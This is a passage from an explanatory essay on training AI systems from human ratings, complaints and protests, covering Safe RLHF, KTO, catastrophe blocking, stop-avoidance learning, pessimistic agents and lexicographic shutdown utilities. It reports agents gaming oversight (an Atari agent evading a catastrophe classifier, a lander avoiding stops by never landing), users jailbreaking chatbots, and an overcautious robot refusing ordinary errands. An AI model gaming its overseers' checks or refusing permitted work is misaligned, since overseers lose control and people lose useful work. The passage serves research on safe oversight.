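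### A separate score for harm

A rater who can only pick the better of two answers has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more when the two conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is more helpful because it is complete and well organised, while the other is less harmful because it refuses.

Safe RLHF therefore collects two sets of labels. Crowd workers first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it passes all of them. Then they rank answers for helpfulness and, as a separate question, for harmlessness. (They agreed with each other somewhat more often on the separate questions than on a combined one.) The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm labels train a second network, the cost model $C$, with the loss

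$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer marked harmful and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two terms set the zero point that the first lacks, by pushing the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

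Dai and colleagues wanted the language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. That proved too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. During training, a multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty on harm. It rises while the average is over the limit and falls once the average is within it, so that the model does not become needlessly cautious. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than adjusting $\lambda$ during training.

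Three rounds of this training cut harmful answers on their test questions from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by the crowd workers, and also made the model more helpful. But the method limits only the average harm score, so it can allow a very harmful answer if the others are harmless enough. For example, ninety-nine answers scored −1 and one scored +50 average about −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while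 the model is writing.

### Making bad answers count for more

Another approach keeps one objective and gives bad answers more weight. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments with gambles, the typical person weighted a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point such as what they already had.

Ethayarajh and colleagues built a training method on this theory and named it KTO, for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. It needs no pairs, only answers that somebody has marked good or bad. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and $z_0$ a reference point based on the model's overall drift. The method maximises

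$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(k(r-z_0)\big)&\text{if the answer is marked good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(k(z_0-r)\big)&\text{if it is marked bad}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ controls how quickly the value levels off. Loss aversion would mean setting $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$. By default, however, both are 1. When the numbers of good and bad examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total influence of the bad ones. They found this by experiment, and suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. When they halved $\lambda_D$, so that each bad answer counted twice as much as a good one, the model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 52.6 to 30.5. They suggest favouring the bad examples only for tasks such as preventing toxic output. KTO thus offers loss aversion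 as a setting, and its users normally leave it off. Turning it on would still give every bad answer the same extra weight, whether it was toxic or tedious.

KTO learns well from cheap labels. At sizes from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it still matched or beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

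The formula also discounts labels that strongly contradict the model. Suppose a rater marks an answer bad when its scaled score, $k(r-z_0)$, is 5. That label has about a thirty-eighth of the influence it would have had at a score of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, a surprising label has more influence than an expected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues see the discount as protection against mislabelled data, but admit that it may also discard examples the model needs. If the model is confident that an answer is good, the formula discounts a rater's objection as probable noise without any separate evidence of a mistake, even when the rater has spotted a danger that everyone else missed.

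### What the laboratories do now

By 2026 human labels were only one part of training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the later stages of training aim to align the model's behaviour with a constitution, a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. Crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the training section of the next model's card.

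AI models now do some of the judging. In Constitutional AI, the original version of this technique, Anthropic trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, and used AI feedback to evaluate outputs. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that synthetic documents reflecting the constitution, demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement-learning tasks each made the model less likely to misbehave in tempting situations unlike those it had trained on.

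OpenAI's documents are less specific about who judges what. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It called its approach to preventing disallowed content in GPT-5 "safe-completions".

When Claude ranks two responses, the ranking is still a label, and training still moves the model towards the responses ranked higher. An AI judge can apply a principle to a case that no crowd worker has seen, and a written principle, unlike a click, can include a reason. But using an AI judge also makes the influence of human distress less direct. Someone's distress at a harmful answer affects the next model only if it leads a crowd worker to label such answers as harmful or the drafters to change the document. Anthropic's short account of its training data and crowd workers does not give the weight of the workers' labels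 relative to Claude's rankings.

### Complaints that nobody meant as ratings

Users also react without being asked, by rephrasing a question, pointing out a mistake, or swearing. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who were using an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns. A language model that classified the tone of their messages found a positive or negative reaction in about 8%, and most of those were negative. The model at first labeled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers filtered them out. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model's labels 75% of the time. Nam and colleagues note that tone reflects what the developer thinks of an answer, so a developer can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand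 or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, from a service that offered free access to GPT models in return for the logs. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, but little of it was praise. They also found that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the LMSYS users who praised an answer were jailbreaking the model (coaxing it past its safety training) and encouraging it to go further.

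A model trained on this praise would learn to comply with harmful requests. The logs contain the reactions of the person who asked, but often not those of the people a harmful answer would hurt. Even a user who is hurt may not complain, for example because they have just filled the bathroom with chlorine gas and need to get out.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make useful training data. In some conditions a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the answers, either with or without seeing the user's complaint, and a weaker model learned to imitate the result. These are the scores for one weaker model, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations:

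| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers marked good or bad by the user's reaction (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Rewritten answers from random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Rewritten answers that had drawn complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Knowing what the user had complained about helped most on short questions and did the most damage on hard ones, while knowing only whether the user was pleased helped very little. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

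*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had more success by using complaints only to identify what to avoid. It started with about 89,000 WildChat conversations, in which an automatic method based on GPT-4 had found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. For each complaint, the model in training wrote a new answer that took the complaint into account. DPO then trained it to prefer the new answer to the one the user had complained about, and the process repeated. Two rounds with about 4,000 examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method that used the praised answers as examples to imitate lowered the score to 37.9. Nobody asked the original users whether the new answers were better, so DRIFT relies on the assumption that a second attempt usually improves on a failed one.

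It also relies on GPT-4's guesses about which users were dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can make such guesses, using 107 English conversations in which the users themselves had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. Random guessing would also score 17.8% on the study's measure, which rewards a detector for ranking those messages above the rest. The best detectors that read the users' messages scored about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone and only about 20% when also given the answer the user was replying to.

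The examples show why it is hard to detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message. One user asked for "10 more" uses for a brick and then for "5 more", and the second request followed an answer that the user had marked as dissatisfying. A Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme, yet had not marked its answer as dissatisfying. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some detectors in English but was little or no help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. The English sample was small and the others were tiny. Still, these results are a reason to doubt large datasets in which a model labelled which users were unhappy.

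### Predicting an alarm without explaining it

Supporters of this approach mostly defend it on practical grounds. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that simple verdicts are more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for complaints, since only 1–3% of users will rate an answer when asked. Developers can also start work without first deciding whether their raters are short-sighted, biased or prone to panic, which is an advantage because a wrong model of human raters can badly mislead a value learner.

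Labels also allow a straightforward test that doesn't exist for claims about somebody's hidden utility function. Developers can set some judgements aside, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the held-out judgements it predicts. When Dai and colleagues did this with labels from all three rounds, their reward model picked the more helpful answer 74% of the time. Their cost model picked the more harmful answer 70% of the time and sorted safe answers from harmful ones with 86% accuracy.

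But the test only checks whether the model predicts the label. In the dam example, 95 of 590 alarms were genuine. Suppose the other 495 all came from a gauge that sticks in cold weather. A reward model trained on the alarms will learn that releasing water in the cold is harmful. It will also predict the alarms held back for testing, because the same gauge produced them, and training on more of them will only make it more confident. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot correct for this, because it assumes that mistakes are random. If the engineers replace the gauge, a value learner that accounted for the fault can start treating cold-weather alarms as evidence of harm and their absence as evidence of safety. The reward model will keep penalising cold-weather releases until new labels outweigh the old ones.

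More detailed labels help only partly. The 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF record what kind of harm a rater saw, and the text of a complaint may describe what went wrong, but neither shows what the person believed or whether the belief was true. A rater who misreads the plunger answer and marks it as dangerous leaves the same record as one who correctly marks the bleach answer as dangerous.

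## The view that reactions to serious harm should set limits

A reward model can make a harmful answer rare, but it can't rule the answer out. A value learner that weighs an alarm by Bayes's rule doesn't rule anything out either. In the dam example, the system stopped after the alarm partly because a harmless release was worth only +10. If it had been worth +200, the expected utility would have been

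$$0.839\times200+0.161\times(-800)\approx+39$$

and the system would have opened the gates with a 16% chance of flooding a town. Some researchers think that ordinary benefits should never justify a risk like that. On their view, a protest against serious harm sets a limit on what the system may do, and the system picks the best plan that stays within it. (Safe RLHF's cap on the average harm score is a weak version of this idea.)

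### Why a good average isn't enough

Most learning algorithms try everything and keep what works. The usual guarantee is that their average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this is little comfort if a single mistake can be catastrophic. They score each step by $\mu_t$, the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, and try to maximise the product

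$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

which is the probability of getting through all $T$ steps. A system that is 99.9% safe at every step has an excellent average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance, it would have to keep the risk at each step to about one in a million. It can't learn to do that by trial and error, because it sees only whether a catastrophe has happened and never how likely one was.

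### Blocking and stopping

The most direct way to enforce a limit is to have a person block harmful actions before they take effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents learning to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training. The researchers set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though it would also block some safe actions.

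Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these events in every game.

| Game | Chosen catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

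Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying. A death at the right moment let it repeat Level 1, where points were easier to get than on Level 2. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the classifier failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. All three catastrophes were also easy to avert at the last moment. A person who had to foresee a catastrophe hundreds of frames ahead would need to understand the game much better.

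Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, in which the agent received large penalties for catastrophes but nobody blocked them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty that large. The number of catastrophes fell sharply but never reached zero. One reason is that an agent with no prior knowledge has to try an action, or something like it, before it can learn that the action is bad.

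The other reason is that the agent can forget. Once it avoids a catastrophe, it stops seeing examples of it, and further training can overwrite what it learned. In Pong, the probability that a fully trained agent gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophes. With learning on, the same kind of agent attempted a catastrophe in about 8% of episodes.

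The drawback of blocking is the labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But $\rho$ was low only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned not to, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they put the time at a year or more. Real catastrophes are rare too, so a person watching a fairly safe system would wait a very long time for examples.

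To make an emergency stop, a supervisor only has to end the attempt, not supply a better action. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a system learns only to avoid such stops. In one of its simulations, the supervisor stops a lunar lander if it descends too fast near the ground, so the lander can avoid every stop by never going near the ground.

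Their geometry describes this problem in general. For any way of behaving, let $d(s,a)$ be how often the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $\phi(s,a)$ be the chance that the supervisor stops it when it does. The average stop rate is a linear function of $d$. The possible values of $d$ form a many-sided solid, and the behaviours with the fewest stops form one face of it. This face is a single point if the supervisor stops everything that an expert wouldn't do, but if the supervisor stops only one terrible action, it is very large and includes many useless behaviours.

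Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from a prior policy $\pi_0$, a rough version of the skill that the system might have learned from demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The first term penalises stops and the second penalises departures from the prior policy. The paper proves that the best policy by this measure never has a higher stop rate than the prior, and has a lower one unless the prior's was already as low as possible. If some policy avoids every stop, avoiding stops takes absolute priority as $\omega$ shrinks towards zero, and resemblance to the prior matters only for choosing among the policies that do so. The guarantee applies only to stops, so it doesn't cover harm that the supervisor fails to notice.

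RIFT landed successfully, while RLIF, an earlier method that only avoided stops, stayed in the air. RIFT also did better at simulated running and walking. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of landings and RLIF in 1%. But RIFT depends on a useful prior, and it barely improved when the prior had learned only from stops. The supervisor in all of these experiments was another trained policy or a fixed rule, so how well RIFT would work with a frightened person's timing is untested.

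### Dangers that nobody has protested about

A supervisor can stop a danger only if they recognise it in time. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that is cautious before anybody objects. It assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

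In the dam example with $\beta=0.95$, the model in which the release is harmless has 99% of the probability before the alarm, so the agent considers only that model and opens the gates. After the alarm, that model has only 84%, so the agent must also consider the flood, and it keeps the gates shut. It would do so even if a harmless release were worth +200, or if it scored the flood at −50. But if nervous engineers raised the alarm at a quarter of harmless releases, the harmless model would keep 96% after an alarm, still above $\beta$. The agent would then ignore the flood and open the gates, although the expected-utility rule would have kept them shut.

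Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It defers when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event $E$.

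The proof uses a neat trick. For the true world $\mu$, imagine a second world that is identical until $E$ happens and then pays no reward ever again. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no experience can tell the two apart, so the second keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the first's probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes the second world into account, and any plan that leads to $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ without the mentor is at most

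$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start. Nobody has to define $E$ or even be able to recognise it, which is remarkable. The price is extreme caution. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, getting the bound down to 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. (A long period of following the mentor first would help, by raising the agent's probability for the true world.)

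The agent is just as wary of unprecedented good events. The result also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor won't cause the catastrophe. The calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian calculation altogether. Their agent never sees its payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. To decide when to ask, it relies on an assumption they call local generalization: advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$

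$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If the engineers approved a release yesterday and the reservoir is a centimetre higher today, their approval probably still holds. After a storm, the agent should ask them again.

The assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, the agent's rate of asking and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's both go to zero over time.

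A system can easily avoid catastrophe if it does nothing useful, so in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward. They begin with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can't tell which is which on its own. They prove that if it can ask a mentor for help, it will eventually earn nearly as much per step as the mentor while asking less and less often, even though it can never start again.

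"Eventually" may mean a very long time. The bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. The agent is also always compared with its mentor, so if the mentor would flood the town, the agent may learn to flood it too.

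### Harms that no benefit can offset

A designer could also write the limit into the utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains why this is awkward with ordinary numbers, using the example of an instruction to shut down. Suppose obeying the instruction earns a bonus of 100 and each task is worth up to 10. Eleven tasks can then outweigh the bonus. A bigger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus makes the system useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so the system can't tell a good plan from a poor one.

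The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks plans the way a dictionary ranks words. Each plan gets a list of scores, such as

$$[\text{obeys the instruction},\ \text{value of the task}]$$

In a lexicographic ranking, the system compares the first scores and uses the second only if the first are equal. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-Archimedean. Ordinary numbers are Archimedean, meaning that enough copies of any small positive amount will exceed any large one. A lexicographic ranking lacks this property, so no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of disobedience.

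The paper also argues that a system should allow for incomplete preferences, where a person doesn't rank two options. Suppose a plan scores +10 for convenience and −8 for safety, and someone has to say yes or no. She will say yes if she gives convenience more than 44% of the weight. If her weighting varies a little from day to day, so will her answer, and the system may treat this as human error. The system could instead let her say that the options aren't comparable. If it acted only when a plan was at least as good by every standard she holds, and better by some, it would not carry out this plan, however convenient it was.

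Finite weights can enforce such a limit for a single decision if the task reward has a maximum size $B$. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds up five scores with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. In order of priority, the scores reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. With $B=1$ and a smallest possible penalty of 0.1 for an irreversible effect, the weights 35, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions. Any irreversible effect then subtracts at least $0.1\times21=2.1$ from the total, while a better task reward can add at most 2.

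Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to scores that the system has learned imperfectly, but the conditions are much harder to meet. The proof requires the margin that protects against irreversible effects, which is always less than $\alpha_4$, to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, so this is possible only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. A reward at the next step would then be worth less than a ninth of the same reward now, and the system could hardly plan ahead. Pronovost and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 0.99 for their lander.

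### Tiny risks and mistaken objectors

The main objection to absolute limits is that nearly every action carries some risk of a terrible outcome. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives the example of a robot sent to get coffee by car. Driving might kill somebody, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to go, though staying at home isn't perfectly safe either. A lexicographic system considers usefulness only when two plans are equally safe, which real plans almost never are. It would choose the plan with the lower chance of a death even if the difference were one in a trillion, so its other goals would hardly ever matter.

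The designer could let the robot drive by setting a threshold, such as treating any risk below one in a million as zero. But a robot that took a risk of one in a million on each of a million trips would have about a 63% chance of killing someone. The threshold therefore has to apply to the system's whole lifetime, as Cohen and Hutter's bound does. Whoever chooses the threshold will also take usefulness into account. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a classifier that blocks far too much and relaxing it until the agent can learn the game. That is sensible, but it brings back the trade-off between harm and benefit that the limit was supposed to exclude.

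Absolute limits also give a lot of power to people who are wrong. Suppose 20 engineers can each veto a release of water from a dam, and each independently objects to 5% of harmless releases. Together they will veto 64% of harmless releases. Adding more engineers would make the dam safer, but they would veto so many harmless releases that it would be nearly useless.

Human review could correct false alarms. Saunders and colleagues propose that when a system suspects an action will lead to an unfamiliar situation, it should block the action and send it to a person to judge later. If protests worked the same way, they would suspend a plan without cancelling it. In the original dam example, 590 of 10,000 releases set off an alarm, and a careful reviewer could restore the 495 harmless ones. This works well when the plan can wait. If the reservoir is about to overflow, waiting may flood a town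 too, and a rule that forbids both releasing the water and waiting can't guide the decision.

There is some evidence that a system can learn its task despite mistaken objections. Pronovost and colleagues added random false stops to their lander's training. When 90% of otherwise successful flights ended in a false stop, the lander still learned to land 91% of the time. When 99% did, it landed 61% of the time. They also tried a consistently overcautious supervisor, which stopped descents at speeds that an expert would use. RIFT learned to descend more slowly and to circle back for a second attempt if the first one failed. So a system can sometimes satisfy an unreasonable objector without overriding anybody, but not if the objector rejects every way of doing the task, as engineers who protest at every release do.

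Nayebi proves that a system can defer perfectly to people and still do net harm. To show that his own design benefits people on average, he has to assume that the human stops the system whenever stopping is better, and that shutting down isn't itself harmful.

Another reply is to keep absolute limits few and narrow. A command to shut down is fairly clear, a system can tell whether it has complied, and designers can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. "Do not kill" is much vaguer, and its consequences are much less certain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* concludes that broader limits are harder to apply but still possible, if something can bring the system to a safe state when a limit stops it. For the dam, that might mean engineers who can work the gates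 by hand. The system would still have to judge which protests are about a catastrophe and which are about an ordinary loss.

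## The view that people often have no settled preference to infer

A system assumes that a protester already had a view about the outcome, whether it weighs the protest as evidence, learns to predict it or treats it as a limit. Suppose a power company asks people who live below a dam whether they would accept a slightly higher risk of flooding in return for cheaper electricity. Most have probably never thought about it, but they will answer anyway, and their answers may depend on how the company words the question.

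Critics of preference-based alignment think people often have no settled preference to infer. They make three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. The first is that people form many of their preferences while answering a question, so those answers don't reveal preferences they already had. The second is that some values don't fit on a single scale, even within one person. The third is that different people's values don't merge into one utility function that a system could maximise for everybody.

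### Preferences that people build as they answer

In decision theory, a preference is an ordering of two options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people work out these orderings from their reasons and values. In their model, people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. An engineer might judge a release of water by its safety, cost and fairness to the farmers downstream. She may weigh these differently after a drought, so a record of what she chose last spring is a poor guide to what she would choose now unless it includes her reasons.

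*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a historical example of why the reasons matter. American law once held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, that rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, presumably because landowners lost little and travellers gained a lot. A system that had learned only that people favoured unlimited ownership could not have worked out that the rule should change.

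Choices can also mislead about what people want. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often keep pointing at the fuller tray, even though they understand the rule. A learner that assumed that their choices showed what they wanted would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

Sotala's own tentative proposal is that human values are concepts that people have come to care about because they associate them with past rewards. On this view, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept is part of how the brain stores the concept's value. These feelings change with the situation, so someone walking alone at night may suddenly dislike a familiar route. They also spread to related things. A person who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about anything that could lead to another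 invitation. A system that took this anxiety as a measure of how harmful invitations are would be badly wrong, even though the anxiety is real.

### An audit of harm ratings

If people form some answers on the spot, training data should show signs of this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such signs in two datasets of human ratings. They start from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that, on several political issues, people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a range from those that give no information about a person's values to those that give a great deal, and they put answers like these at the no-information end.

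| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | Ratings of trivial content jump around | Discard it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | A view built from whatever stands out at the time | New wording changes the rating | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread answer or a misunderstood task | A high rating for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
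| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Similar ratings across times and wordings | Train on it |

To tell these apart, they suggest asking the same question twice, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to several questions about the same value. None of these checks would catch annotators who each use a word consistently but disagree about what it means. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable.

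The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

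These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes, which that rule nearly guarantees.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is about harm. In it, 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests that asked for the same thing in different words, and found three pairs. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

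One pair of requests asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" averaged 80, the other averaged 65, and one annotator gave them 100 and 0. A single researcher judged whether the requests in each pair were equivalent, and those judgements are debatable. In another pair, for example, one request specified that the user would find an app's weaknesses without exploiting them, while the other asked for detailed steps. Even so, it seems unlikely that someone with a stable view of reactor sabotage would give scores of 100 and 0.

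The most striking claim is that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings in a random set of the same size}}$$

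Both headline figures overstate the effect of removing the less steady annotators. The 13 points are the gap between the steadier half and the less steady half. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less steady one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The flips come from a simulation with panels of five annotators, in which a panel counted a request as harmful if most of its members scored it above 50. Panels from the steadier half disagreed with panels from the whole group on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and panels from the less steady half disagreed with them on 11 requests. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two. Dropping half the annotators at random would be a useful comparison, since many of these requests were borderline and a small change could tip them.

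A deeper problem with the measure is that requests within a theme differ. An annotator who rates every question about self-harm at 90 looks more consistent than one who gives 20 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for instructions, though the second may have read more carefully. This could partly explain why the "steadier" annotators gave higher ratings.

So the audit gives good evidence that wording affects some people's harm ratings, and that the choice of annotators matters in borderline cases. It does not show that the steadier annotators are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The audit also provides little evidence about obvious dangers, since both reactor requests averaged well over 50. Non-attitudes seem more likely where people have no relevant experience, as with survey questions about human extinction.

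Some of the disagreement is systematic, too. Li and colleagues found that people who had encountered more toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings, while annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. These effects were small: annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while features of the requests explained 27%. But a developer who treated all disagreement as noise would average away differences that may reflect people's experiences.

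### Feelings as evidence about one's own values

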